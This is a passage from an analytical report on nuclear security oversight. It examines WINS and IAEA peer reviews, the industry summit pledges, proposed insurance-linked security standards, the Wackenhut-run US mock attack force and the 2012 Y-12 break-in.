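Even 20 missions a year would not give security an equivalent of INPO. Nilsson and colleagues counted more than 700 facilities that might be candidates for a review, and visiting each every five years would take about 140 reviews a year. They therefore wanted the IAEA to concentrate on national systems and visit a few sites as examples, while national regulators checked the rest. They also encouraged operators to set up their own system of mutual reviews.

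### Is secrecy the real obstacle?

Operators have serious reasons to keep peer reviewers out. To judge whether a site has enough guards, a reviewer must know how many attackers they have to defeat, and that number is in the state's secret design basis threat. INPO's evaluators, in contrast, compare plants with written objectives that all INPO members share. A security finding could also help an attacker until the site has fixed the problem, which may take months if it requires a new wall.

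Secrecy limits who can do a review and who can read it, but it doesn't rule one out. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and strong reasons for caution, let Russian and Chinese experts assess the protection of one of its sites. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have hosted missions too. If governments can accept foreign reviewers, a utility could accept a few cleared colleagues from another utility in the same country.

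Security clearances are a bigger problem for international teams. One country may not accept another's clearance, and checking each expert takes time. Reviews within a country would avoid most of these problems, but only where there are several operators to exchange staff. A country with one nuclear company has to find reviewers abroad or outside the industry.

Differences in national rules also complicate a visit. A reviewer from a country with armed guards at every plant may give poor advice to a site that must by law rely on the police. These differences make scores harder to compare, though a reviewer can still ask whether the police know the site and have practiced there. WANO's reviewers also work under many different national rules.

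Cost is a weak reason for large operators to avoid peer review of security. WINS's method for irradiation plants takes at most six days of experts' time on site, plus preparation and writing, and operators already pay for INPO's much larger reviews. A hospital or university with a tight budget has more reason to worry about the cost. WINS suggests that operators could save money by reviewing each other in turn, but recognizes that competitors might find this difficult because they would reveal commercial secrets to each other.

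Fear of exposure is a more convincing reason for not requesting a review. A written report creates a record that the company knew about a weakness. If the board refuses to pay for repairs and somebody later exploits the weakness, that record could end careers or help a plaintiff in court. A manager can avoid this risk by never asking for a review. WINS's promise that the host owns the results reduces the fear, but it also removes most of the pressure to act on them.

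Secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle to peer review than the lack of consequences for operators that don't ask for it. Reviews of management and culture require sharing few secrets, and WINS has offered them for years, yet few sites seem to buy them. An operator that doesn't ask WINS for a review saves the fee, whereas an American utility that stayed out of INPO's reviews would have trouble with its insurer.

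Demand for WINS's service is low, but sites have other security checks: regulators inspect them, and some large companies test their own defenses. An operator may reasonably feel that it has enough inspectors already. Regulators mainly check compliance, though, and a company's own staff may share the blind spots of the people they check.

### What a visitor can learn without secrets

Every area of security has parts that an uncleared visitor can judge and parts that depend on sensitive details.

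| Subject | Open to most visitors | Needs sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Whether directors discuss security, pay for it and follow the rules themselves | Very little |
| Staff | Whether people know their duties and report odd behavior | The results of background checks, and who can enter the most sensitive areas |
| Barriers and alarms | Whether staff maintain the equipment and investigate alarms | Where the blind spots are and how long each barrier would hold |
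| Response | Whether guards and police train together | How many would come, with what weapons and how soon |
| Computer systems | Who installs updates and handles incidents | Network plans and flaws that nobody has fixed |

The items in the right-hand column determine whether a site could stop a determined attack. If intruders need six minutes after the first alarm to reach the nuclear material and the guards need eight minutes to stop them, the guards will be too late, even if the site's training records are perfect and every employee takes the threat seriously. A team that reviewed only culture could still judge such a site favorably.

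Those times mean little if nobody responds to the alarm. Guards who hear ten false alarms a night may stop checking them, and reviewers could learn this from a few frank interviews but would not learn it by studying the site plan. INPO's first warnings at Peach Bottom were similarly about supervisors who would not correct poor work. Reviewers can find that kind of failure without knowing anything about the design basis threat.

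Operators could therefore divide the work between two groups. Colleagues from other companies could review management, culture and training, while security-cleared inspectors or mock attack teams could look for ways to get into the site. The two groups would have to share some findings, because a guard force with poor leadership is also likely to respond slowly.

### The aim for 2020

In 2015 WINS set a goal that by 2020 operators and related organizations in some countries would have a peer review program for the management of nuclear security, with reviews growing in scope and frequency. The goal was modest because it left out the most secret subjects and did not require every country to take part.

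WINS has since produced several of the tools for such a program. Besides the method for irradiation plants, it has one for reviewing national training centers. Another WINS paper, available only on request, explains how to review whether a nuclear facility's security systems are ready for use.

The program itself does not seem to have followed, so the aim was very likely not met. WINS still advertises its service on its website by saying that "very few avenues exist" for one operator to review another's security. A single completed review in 2024 is also hard to reconcile with reviews becoming more frequent. Some operators may exchange visits privately, so the true number could be higher, but WINS would have good reason to mention a successful program even if it kept the findings secret.

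More guidance will probably not change this, since operators already have methods they could use. A regulator or an insurer could do more by asking each site to have an outside review of its security management every few years. It could ask for proof that the review took place and that the site had fixed the most urgent problems, without collecting the full report, so the details would stay at the site. Operators would then have a reason to take part.

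### The six questions

| Question | WINS reviews | IPPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Nobody. A site hires WINS if it wants a review. | No state has to invite a mission, though 35 states promised in 2014 to use peer review. |
| Who inspects? | Outside experts whom the host accepts. | Five to nine experts, mostly from other countries, including IAEA staff. |
| Who sees the result? | The host, which decides whether to show anyone else. | The state and the IAEA. A few states have published parts. |
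| What follows a bad result? | The host draws up its own plan. WINS cannot impose anything. | Recommendations and sometimes a follow-up mission. The IAEA cannot enforce them. |
| Who pays? | The host, through a commercial fee. | Governments, which fund the IAEA. |
| What evidence shows an effect? | Very little, because the results are confidential. | Follow-up missions that report progress in general terms, as in Switzerland. |

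## Industry pledges and the proposal for voluntary security standards

At a series of summits between 2010 and 2016, nuclear industry leaders promised to do more for security than their regulators required. But an operator loses little by never asking for a security review. In January 2016, Decker and Rauhut proposed a financial incentive to do this additional work. Insurers and lenders would offer better terms to operators that could prove they met a security standard.

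### Four industry summits

About 50 national leaders attended each of the four Nuclear Security Summits, in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The nuclear industry held its own summit alongside each one. WINS attended the first three, and its director, Roger Howsley, chaired the advisory committee for the 2014 meeting in Amsterdam.

The 2014 participants made the shared-fate argument, declaring that a harmful event involving nuclear material anywhere was a harmful event everywhere. According to Decker and Rauhut, one working group drew up principles under which boards of directors would oversee security. The participants also recommended that the industry share good practice in security as it already did in safety, to the extent national laws allowed.

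More than 350 people came to the 2016 summit, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Joint Industry Statement Delivered to Nuclear Security Summit* (2016). The institute, which represents the US nuclear industry on policy, coordinated the meeting. Its board of advisors came from 24 organizations, including private and state-owned companies. The participants promised to secure all nuclear and radioactive material in industrial use, improve their practices through training and peer review, and treat computer security as more than a compliance matter. They also promised workplace incentives for good security and asked WANO to consider security in its reviews. In 2014 industry leaders had wanted security staff to be demonstrably competent, and in 2016 they wanted the same of senior executives.

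Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept these promises. *Re-energizing Nuclear Security*, a Stimson Center report (Decker, Umayam and colleagues, 2017), describes the promises as non-binding statements of intent from a small part of the global industry. It also points out that each state decides what "effective" security means, so a company could claim to have kept the main promise just by obeying its national rules.

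Some of the governments' promises were easier to check. A country either has highly enriched uranium or it doesn't, and Decker and colleagues reported that 29 countries and Taiwan had removed all of theirs since international efforts began. The industry supported this work too, but could not complete it alone. ExchangeMonitor's *Industry Leaders Commit to Ongoing Nuclear Security Enhancements* (2016) reports that the expected date for converting the world's civilian research reactors to safer fuel had slipped from 2018 to about 2035, partly because Russia did not treat the conversion as a priority. Kent Cole, who led the industry's working group on materials, said companies could not change Russia's priorities by themselves, but suggested that those doing business with Russian organizations could consider the issue when deciding what to buy.

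Kaser and Howsley (2020) write in *Advancing Good Practice* that the drafting of the promises was not fully inclusive, and that companies disagreed about the promises and about how much of security was their responsibility. Greg Kaser worked for the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body, and Howsley had helped run the 2014 summit, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the disagreement.

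### The forum that faded

WINS wanted an "effective and sustainable international industry forum" to be carrying out the summit promises by 2020. The most direct attempt to create one was the Nuclear Industry Steering Group for Security, which former advisers to the 2016 summit set up later that year. Decker and colleagues hoped it would speak for the industry to international organizations and develop guidance for companies on managing security, but they were unsure whether it could win broad support.

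It apparently could not. In *Nuclear Security at the Multilateral and Industry Levels*, a paper for NTI, Barrow (2023) found no notable work by the group, which no longer seemed to meet despite an attempt to revive it in 2018. Barrow also writes that the industry took little part in international discussions by then. When the parties to the amended treaty on physical protection met in 2022 to review it, 11 non-governmental organizations registered as observers. Only one was a nuclear company, and one other represented the industry.

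Barrow blames some governments for resisting closer links between the IAEA and industry, and most companies for showing little interest in taking part. The summits had given executives a deadline and an audience of national leaders. After the summits ended, a company could save staff time and travel costs by not taking part, without anyone noticing.

The World Nuclear Association's security working group did continue for at least a few years. The association reorganized it in 2018, partly in response to the industry summits, and agreed on new terms of reference in 2019. Members discuss insider threats, computer security and company governance, but they do not share classified information. Kaser and Howsley describe the group's purpose as sharing good practice and forming an industry view. The terms of reference they quote do not include checking whether companies have kept their summit promises.

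Some of this work happens within countries. The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Industry (Civil) Security Sub Group* describes a group that brings together government, regulators and industry and develops guidance suited to the United Kingdom. That guidance may be more useful to a British security manager than a global declaration, but it does not help a country with one operator and an inexperienced regulator.

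WINS therefore did not achieve its aim. The industry had places to discuss security, but no lasting international body was carrying out its promises. Industry associations still issue joint statements when governments meet. The preamble to the Nuclear Industry Associations' *Nuclear Industry Statement* (2026), issued at a summit in Paris that March, presents nuclear power as an answer to climate change and rising energy demand. This emphasis is not surprising at a summit on nuclear energy in general, but similar audiences once gathered specifically to discuss security.

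### Security in annual reports

Companies could give outsiders some assurance without letting them into a site by reporting each year on how their boards oversee security. A company might report how often its board discussed security, which director was responsible for it, and whether an outside team had reviewed the guards' training. These details would at least let investors and neighbors see whether the directors were paying attention, while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

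In early 2014 WINS studied what operators and regulators had already published. According to WINS, the study covered the major nuclear power operators and the regulators in every state due to attend that year's summit in The Hague. WINS compared how organizations governed security with how they governed safety, and collected good examples for others to copy. Before the 2016 summit, it did a second study, which covered the 53 states that had attended in 2014 and used a wider set of criteria. WINS's announcement of the second study does not include the number of reports that discussed security oversight.

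One of WINS's aims for 2020 was for an increasing number of operators, regulators, police forces and government departments to publish "meaningful governance reports" on security. WINS set no starting figure or target, so a handful of new reports could technically have met the aim.

A working group at the 2016 industry summit proposed ten questions that a company could answer in its annual report without revealing sensitive information. The company would state whether it had followed a given security policy or measure and, if not, explain why. For example, a board that had postponed an outside review would have to admit it publicly or leave a question noticeably unanswered.

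Decker and colleagues thought this might be the summit's most important recommendation and wanted the new steering group to develop it. After the group failed, the ten questions had no obvious sponsor. Some companies may have adopted them anyway, but without a count from before and after 2020, nobody can say whether reporting became more common.

### Making good security pay

Because operators can break a promise without penalty, WINS had also looked for ways to give them a financial reason to improve. It held three roundtables on the subject between 2011 and 2013 and in February 2012 published *The Use of Market Mechanisms to Improve Security in the Commercial Nuclear Power Sector*. The project recommended that operators taking voluntary security measures get cheaper terrorism insurance, better loans or higher credit ratings. WINS also wanted directors to understand that they and their companies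 might be liable for poor security decisions.

Decker and Rauhut developed these ideas into a fuller proposal, which works in four steps:

1. Operators, insurers, lenders and regulators agree on a standard for one area of security, such as computer security or protection against insiders.
2. Operators choose whether to adopt it.
3. Independent auditors check whether each operator meets it.
4. Operators that pass get something in return, such as lower premiums, cheaper loans, some protection from liability or recognition by the regulator.

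Decker and Rauhut preferred outside audits to peer review alone or to self-certification, which is cheaper but less credible. To deal with secrecy, they proposed varying how much detail each group received. Regulators would see the most, insurers and lenders would see enough to set their terms, and the public would get a general assurance. Some interviewees worried that staff would be less honest with reviewers if the results were shared beyond the site.

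They also avoided the most secret subjects, at least at first. According to WINS's summary of a companion brief, they proposed a regional trial with three standards, covering safety and security culture, computer security, and compliance with export rules.

They wanted WINS to lead the work, but their advice warrants some caution because Rauhut had been a strategic adviser to WINS, where she led roundtables and wrote policy papers on the business case for security. The report discloses this in her biography. A US State Department program that supported WINS also helped pay for the research. The argument may still be right, but WINS's papers and the Stimson report are not two independent sources for it.

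### What one operator would gain

Suppose a hypothetical plant costs $250 million a year to run, including $4 million for insurance, and that meeting the new standard, including audits, would add $1.5 million a year. A 10 percent discount from the insurer would save the operator $400,000, leaving it $1.1 million worse off. The insurer would have to cut the premium by 37.5 percent to cover the cost.

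Loans could make a bigger difference. Suppose the owner has $2 billion to refinance, and a lender takes the certificate as a sign of good management and lowers the interest rate by 0.05 percentage points. That saves $1 million a year and brings the total benefit to $1.4 million, slightly less than the cost of the standard. An owner who has paid off the loans on an older plant would get only the insurance discount.

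The standard might also prevent an expensive attack. The real sabotage at Doel-4 in 2014 reportedly did $37 million of damage to a turbine, and the shutdown reduced income by about $44 million a month. If the invented plant suffered the same damage and closed for four months, it would lose $213 million. Whether the standard is worth its cost then depends on how much less likely it makes such an event:

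| Fall in the yearly chance of sabotage | Expected saving per year | Net result with the loan | Net result without the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $213,000 | Gain of $113,000 | Loss of $887,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $2.13 million | Gain of $2.03 million | Gain of $1.03 million |

In the second case the operator should adopt the standard even without a discount. But sabotage is so rare that neither the operator nor its insurer has the data to tell which row is more accurate. A cautious insurer would offer a small discount or none, and a skeptical finance director would assume the smaller benefit.

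### Insurers and lenders as enforcers

Discounts on insurance premiums would probably have little effect, since the premiums are too small to interest most boards. One insurance executive told Decker and Rauhut that premiums start high for a new plant, fall once it runs steadily, and rise again near the end of its license, when the owner may not recover money spent on maintenance. The owner of a well-guarded old plant could therefore still pay more than the owner of a poorly guarded plant midway through its license.

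Decker and Rauhut saw more promise in making a minimum standard a condition of insurance. The hypothetical operator would then have to spend $1.5 million a year or lose its coverage. Similar pressure makes INPO membership hard to refuse in the United States. In other countries, an operator could usually switch to a less cautious insurer.

Insurers would all have to agree on the condition, and they have some reason to. National groups of nuclear insurers cover part of each other's risks, so a badly run plant in one country can cost insurers in another. Their plant surveys already last three to five days, and some insurers can read WANO's recommendations. Insurers told Decker and Rauhut that they wanted to understand computer security better before offering coverage, and that they were interested in helping to write standards for it. But an insurer that didn't impose the condition could win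 the customers who disliked the standard.

Copying NEIL, the American operators' mutual insurer, would avoid that problem. Decker and Rauhut report that mutual insurance can cost half as much as commercial coverage, a much larger saving than any likely security discount. They looked into expanding the model and found that plant owners generally did not want to take on risks from other countries. Operators would have to trust each other's security before agreeing to share the cost of failures, and they have little way of judging it.

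Lenders have more influence over a new plant, because financing is usually its biggest obstacle. The lenders Decker and Rauhut contacted said they would support a process in which certified compliance reduced their risk. However, when Decker and colleagues wrote in 2017, state-owned companies from China, Russia and South Korea dominated reactor exports and often offered attractive financing. A government that lends money to sell a reactor may not want to delay the sale over a voluntary standard.

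The promised reduction in liability would also be limited. A certificate would not reduce what an operator owes for radiation damage, because the nuclear liability treaties hold operators liable regardless of fault. It might help after an attack that caused a long blackout but released no radiation, because those treaties would not apply and the operator could use the certificate in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable precautions.

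Decker and Rauhut point to two successful examples from computer security. In Britain, the government and insurers developed a set of basic protections called Cyber Essentials, and the government required its suppliers to adopt them. The payment card industry adopted security standards and audits after widespread fraud. British suppliers stood to lose a large customer, and card companies had frequent losses that they could count, but nuclear operators face neither pressure.

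Operators in competitive markets also have little money to spare. Kaser and Howsley explain that a plant selling power at the market price can pay for extra security only by running more efficiently or cutting other spending. Some owners have closed plants rather than pay for required safety upgrades. An owner in that position is unlikely to adopt a voluntary security standard unless someone else covers most of the cost.

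### No standard by 2026

There is no sign that operators, insurers and lenders had adopted such a standard by October 2026. Nearly two years after the proposal, Decker and colleagues were still urging the industry to develop one. Barrow named working groups and discussion forums when he described what remained of the industry's efforts in 2023.

WINS's method for reviewing irradiation plants could supply part of a voluntary security standard. But there is no sign that insurers or lenders reward a plant for a good rating.

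The best place to try the idea would probably be computer security at new plants that need commercial loans. Insurers have already shown interest in the subject, and lenders have the most influence before construction starts. A few lenders could require the same audit without waiting for the whole industry to agree. This approach would still leave out most existing plants, including those whose security may be weakest.

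### The six questions

| Question | Industry summit promises | Proposed security standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Nobody. The participants represented a small part of the industry. | Nobody by law, though insurers or lenders could make it a condition. |
| Who inspects? | Nobody. | Independent auditors. |
| Who sees the result? | There is no result to see unless a company reports on itself. | Regulators in most detail, insurers and lenders in less, and the public in general terms. |
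| What follows a bad result? | Nothing. | The operator misses out on better terms or, under a stricter version, loses its insurance. |
| Who pays? | Each company pays for whatever it decides to do. | Operators, which would hope to recover the cost through cheaper insurance and loans. |
| What evidence shows an effect? | None that separates the promises from what companies would have done anyway. | None, because the standards do not seem to have come into use. |

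## When operators run their own security tests: the US mock attack force and the Y-12 break-in

The industry's summit promises and the proposed standards did not lead to outside tests of security. The United States requires such tests at nuclear power plants, but the operators have had a large part in running them. In 2004 their trade association hired the company that guarded about half of the plants to play the attackers in force-on-force exercises. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, federal officials relied on contractors to report on their own security until three protesters broke in.

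### Choosing the attackers

From 1991 to 2001, the industry supplied the attackers for exercises that the federal regulator, the NRC, ran at power plants. According to *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, the attackers were guards from the plant itself, guards from other plants, or police officers. Guards who attacked their own plant had to embarrass their colleagues to do well.

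The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In April 2003 it issued a new design basis threat, with more attackers and better weapons. It also tried out harder exercises at 14 plants and found that the mock attackers did not always fight like a trained team.

The NRC needed good exercises because it knew little about how each plant would defend itself. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, his testimony to Congress for GAO, Wells (2004) described 12 of the plants' new security plans, which relied almost entirely on an industry template and did not state where guards would stand or how long they would take to get into position. NRC staff were visiting few plants to find out.

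In December 2003 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners five options. The NRC could keep the improvised teams, have each operator train its own team to a common standard, or have the industry train a shared pool of attackers. It could also hire its own team or borrow one from another federal agency. The commissioners chose the shared industry pool. An NRC team would have required 40 recruits, and the staff did not think they could hire them by the October 2004 deadline. The chairman also believed the job belonged to the industry.

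The official who developed the options had in mind something like INPO, with guards from many companies joining the attack force for two or three years and then returning to teach their colleagues. The industry had not wanted a single standing team because it feared the team would eventually become more skilled than the attackers that plants had to be able to defeat.

### The Wackenhut contract

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the operators' trade association, asked for bids in April 2004 and received two. In June it gave a three-year contract to Wackenhut, a security company that supplied guards to about half of the country's nuclear power plants.

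Wackenhut had a clear conflict of interest. If the attackers won at a plant it guarded, the company would look bad and might lose the guard contract, so it had a reason to go easy on those plants. An NRC manager also wondered whether it might attack plants guarded by its competitors more aggressively. Even a company that guarded no plants would have been working for the industry it was testing, since NEI could cancel the attack-force contract with ten days' notice.

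Wackenhut's record made this worse. Wells told Congress that its guards had received unusually high scores in an exercise at a federal nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in June 2003. The Department of Energy (DOE) investigated, and there were allegations of cheating dating back to the mid-1980s. Guards had allegedly studied the attack plans in advance, disabled the sensors that recorded when they were "shot", and put extra people on duty. The investigators confirmed only part of this. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), two guards had improperly seen computer simulations of four scenarios, which may have compromised the results of one test.

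NEI defended its choice by saying that Wackenhut already had the staff, administration and experience to field a team on time. Wackenhut argued that the NRC controlled the exercises and judged the results, and that any security company with suitable experience would face the same complaint. One commissioner pointed out that the old system had a worse conflict, because plants had used their own guards as attackers. A standing team was also likely to be more consistent, because its members took a three-week course and had to meet the NRC's standards. One plant would no longer face a skilled team while another faced a few volunteers.

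These are good arguments for a standing team, but they don't show that Wackenhut had to run it. DOE had offered in June 2003 to supply attackers, but the NRC's staff left the written offer out of their options paper. The chairman later said the staff should have told him. DOE would probably have used a Wackenhut subsidiary, but one that guarded no power plants. The INPO-like arrangement would also have kept any single guard company from being in charge.

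After members of Congress and campaign groups protested, NEI made three promises:

- The head of the attack force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the manager of its nuclear guards.
- The force would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those that competitors guarded.
- Nobody would attack the plant where he or she normally worked.

The promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them, but it checked the team rosters and Wackenhut's organizational chart. About a third of the attackers came from other companies.

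The NRC's own part in the exercises offered more protection. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attackers' plan and decided the result, so Wackenhut could not pick an easy target or declare its own guards the winners. NRC contractors also followed the attackers through the exercise. Wackenhut could still have told the guards what was coming or held back during the attack, though the contractors might have noticed.

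### What investigators found in 2006

By November 2005, the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 power plant sites under the new system. GAO reported in March 2006 that the sites had generally performed well and that the exercises were much more realistic than before. GAO staff had also watched three inspections, each made up of several mock attacks, and seen problems mostly unrelated to Wackenhut.

Some of the problems involved secrecy. During a safety check before one attack, a plant employee made gestures that may have revealed the targets to the guards. At another inspection, the guards could see the attackers getting into position. Many people knew the plans, and the attacks usually came soon after the agreed period began.

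The plants also supplied the exercise's referees, who follow each participant and decide what happens when, for example, somebody sets off an imaginary explosive. One site used staff volunteers with no background in security. The NRC concluded that their poor training was one reason the exercises there had no clear result.

Some or all of the attackers got through that site's perimeter in all three attacks, even though its defenses looked impressive. In two attacks they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether they should have been counted as shot before then. NRC inspectors stayed until the operator had installed more equipment. The operator then told GAO that it had spent $37 million over six months on improvements, including more cameras and better positions for guards. At a second inspection, the NRC found the defense adequate.

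This is strong evidence that the exercises could expose serious weaknesses even when the industry hired the attackers. It also shows why an operator might prefer an easier test.

In May 2006 the NRC's Office of the Inspector General reported that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to limit the conflict of interest. Its investigators had watched exercises at three plants and found no sign that guards knew the plans. But they concluded that nobody could guarantee a complete separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards.

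Exercise dates were less secure. The NRC had given some contractors a three-year schedule and NEI a six-month one, long before they needed them. An operator's employee on loan to NEI may have passed on the date of an exercise at one of that operator's plants. Plants officially learned the date about ten weeks ahead anyway, so an early leak would mainly have given them more time to prepare.

People also moved between jobs that the promises were supposed to keep apart. In March 2006 the Wackenhut vice president who ran the attack force took an operations job elsewhere in the company. The person who took over NEI's oversight of the force later left to work for an operator.

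Neither investigation could rule out a small bias. Comparing results at plants that Wackenhut guarded with results at the others would have revealed only a large difference, because only 20 sites were tested, about ten in each group.

The operators had also influenced how strong the mock attackers would be, which would have limited even a completely independent attack team. GAO found that NRC staff had changed their draft of the 2003 design basis threat after hearing from the industry, though the intelligence had not changed. The commissioners then removed two weapons from the staff's list, and GAO found that they had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to face. The NRC replied that it had asked for comments during drafting so that it could act quickly after September 11, and it denied that its decisions were arbitrary.

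### Congress steps in, and the NRC steps back

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required the exercises at every nuclear power plant at least once every three years. The NRC had already adopted that schedule in November 2004, replacing a cycle of about eight years. Congress also required the NRC to address conflicts of interest in the exercises, but did not stop the industry from providing the attack force. Wackenhut was still supplying it when the Inspector General reported in 2006.

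Congress also wanted to see the results. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains that the agency must describe each evaluation, and any corrections the operator made, in classified and unclassified versions. So lawmakers can learn much more than people living near a plant.

The NRC later made some of the improvements GAO had asked for. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, which follows up on its 2006 recommendations, mentions computer simulations that made tabletop exercises more realistic, as well as work to expand the use of laser weapons.

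On April 3, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Operators will then run the exercises, and NRC staff will observe one at each inspection, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In February, the NRC's staff had recommended a smaller change, in which inspections would include two exercises and operators could choose to do more of the scenario writing.

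The vote also changed the purpose of the exercises, whose outcomes will be about learning and correcting problems, according to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program Including the Force-on-Force Inspection*. The commissioners cut back other security inspections too. Two new annual inspections replace eight of the 11 existing procedures, and computer security inspections will happen every three years instead of every two. The new procedures, including one for force-on-force exercises, were due to take effect on July 1, 2026. In October 2025 the staff had separately proposed a new way of rating how serious a security finding is, which also needed the commissioners' approval.

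The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) justifies the changes by citing 25 years of experience and instructions from Congress and the president to make the agency more efficient. The NRC expects to achieve the same goals with about half the resources.

Edward Lyman, a physicist at the US advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, with the plant's own managers and staff putting on the show. Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report on the vote, also includes his argument that the changes will make it harder to comply with Congress's rule on conflicts of interest. The NRC replied that such conflicts matter much less when an exercise is for training and nobody passes or fails.

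The NRC has a point, because guards have less reason to cheat if a defeat carries no penalty, and they may be more willing to try new tactics. But an operator would still have to pay for any weaknesses an exercise revealed, and a manager who expects a bill like the $37 million one could choose a scenario the guards already handle well. An NRC observer may notice that an exercise is too easy but will learn little about how the plant would have done in a harder one.

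The NRC could reduce this problem by continuing to lead exercises at a few randomly chosen plants each year. If plants did much worse in those exercises than in their own, the agency would know that the operators' tests were too easy.

### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 is a federal plant in Oak Ridge that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for weapons, oversees the site but hires contractors to run it. In 2012, B&W Y-12 managed the plant and its alarms and cameras, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards. The plant's planned security budget that year was about $150 million, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country.

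Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters cut through three fences and reached the building where Y-12 keeps its highly enriched uranium. They were Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). They defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer, but did not get inside. They had got past many of the site's defenses before any guard saw them.

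The alarms went off as they should have, but the guards' supervisors did not promptly send anyone to find out why, and one officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent. When the hammering began, officers assumed maintenance workers were responsible, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

A fixed camera covering the spot where the protesters came in had been out of service for about six months, so an officer inside the building used a movable camera instead, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. It showed the protesters cutting through the barriers, but he didn't notice them. Another security feature would probably have revealed them as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it wasn't working either. Routine tests had checked only whether the device sent a signal, so nobody knew how long the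 feature had been broken.

Repairs were slow because Y-12, unlike the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, did not classify its cameras as critical equipment. DOE required repairs to critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. A senior contractor official at Y-12 spoke of completing repairs in five to ten days, but later admitted that this was only a goal. The same maintenance workers were installing a new $85 million security system, and the backlog of repairs grew. In the meantime, the site sent guards to check places where the equipment had failed. This was meant to be temporary but could go on indefinitely.

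The response was poor too. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or stop them from taking things out of their backpacks. A supervisor finally secured the scene, and a lieutenant locked down the area.

### How the overseers came to rely on the contractors

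Contractors and federal officials at Y-12 received a daily list of broken security equipment, but neither group worked out the combined effect of the failures. The DOE Office of Inspector General traced much of this to a system that NNSA called contractor assurance, in which contractors checked their own performance and federal officials concentrated on results.

Federal officials at the site believed that under this system they could no longer press the contractor to fix equipment, as long as it had identified the fault and put a substitute in place. One said superiors had told them not to evaluate how contractors did their work.

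The federal office at Y-12 used the contractors' self-assessments to write quarterly reports for NNSA's security chief, and NNSA used those reports to rate the contractors. Senior officials therefore saw several favorable documents that all depended on the contractors' own assessments. Before the break-in, they considered Y-12 one of their better and more innovative sites.

A separate DOE office assessed the site in May 2012 but did not correct this impression. It found that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders, and two months later the alarms did detect the intruders. The office had assessed only the alarm system and had not tested whether anyone would respond properly.

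The break-in had other causes besides self-assessment. NNSA had left out an extra barrier around the building during construction, which some officials attributed to cost. Dividing the work between two contractors led to conflicting priorities, and pressure to save money had ended nightly patrols inside the site. Closer oversight might have exposed these problems sooner, but fixing them would still have required funding.

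### After the break-in

NNSA temporarily suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 and ordered B&W Y-12 to explain why it should keep its contract. Within a day, the site reclassified its cameras as critical and started repairs. It later added barriers and reduced false alarms, and the guard company canceled plans to cut 70 jobs. NNSA also moved the guard contract under B&W Y-12, so that one company would be responsible for both guards and equipment.

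The officer who first reached the protesters lost his job in August. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group POGO, argues that he took the blame for other people's failures. The Inspector General's account of his conduct is much less favorable, but he was hardly responsible for the broken camera or the overseers' instructions.

The Inspector General recommended that NNSA review the contractors' security in depth, check the accuracy of what they reported, and make clear what authority its own staff had. NNSA agreed. In August 2012, a DOE inspector found a copy of the next test, a written one for guards, in a WSI-Oak Ridge patrol vehicle the day before some of them were due to take it. Guards at Oak Ridge could again have seen a test in advance, nine years after the disputed exercise there. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, officials had sent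 the questions to the contractor for comment without specific instructions to keep them secret, and the inspectors had to rewrite the test.

Three years after the break-in, the DOE Office of Inspector General issued another audit, *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes the audit's finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but still lacked the comprehensive method NNSA required for managing its security systems together.

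### Sharing practice is a separate job

Both cases show the danger of letting an organization test itself and then treating the result as independent. They are not evidence against an industry body like WINS, which helps its members learn from one another but does not decide whether a plant passes an exercise. A security manager has less reason to hide a problem at a workshop than in a report that affects the company's contract.

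If anything, Y-12 suffered from too little sharing. Pantex already treated cameras as critical and required federal approval before guards could stand in for broken equipment. Y-12's managers might have noticed the difference if they had compared their rules with Pantex's. The Inspector General recommended that NNSA prepare a report for its other sites on the lessons of the break-in. Wells had criticized the NRC for not passing lessons from its security inspections on to other power plants.

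Y-12's managers might not have acted on such advice. They already knew about the broken equipment, but nobody was making them repair it.

### The six questions

| Question | Mock attack force |
|---|---|
| Who must join? | Every US nuclear power plant must hold an exercise at least once every three years. |
| Who inspects? | From 2004, a company that the industry hired played the attackers, while the NRC chose the targets and judged the result. After the phase-out, operators will run the exercises and the NRC will observe. |
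| Who sees the result? | The operator and the NRC in detail. Congress receives classified and unclassified reports. |
| What follows a bad result? | The plant must correct or compensate for the weakness immediately, and the NRC may repeat the exercise. From 2026 the emphasis is on learning. |
| Who pays? | The industry paid for the attackers through NEI's contract, and each operator pays for its own improvements. |
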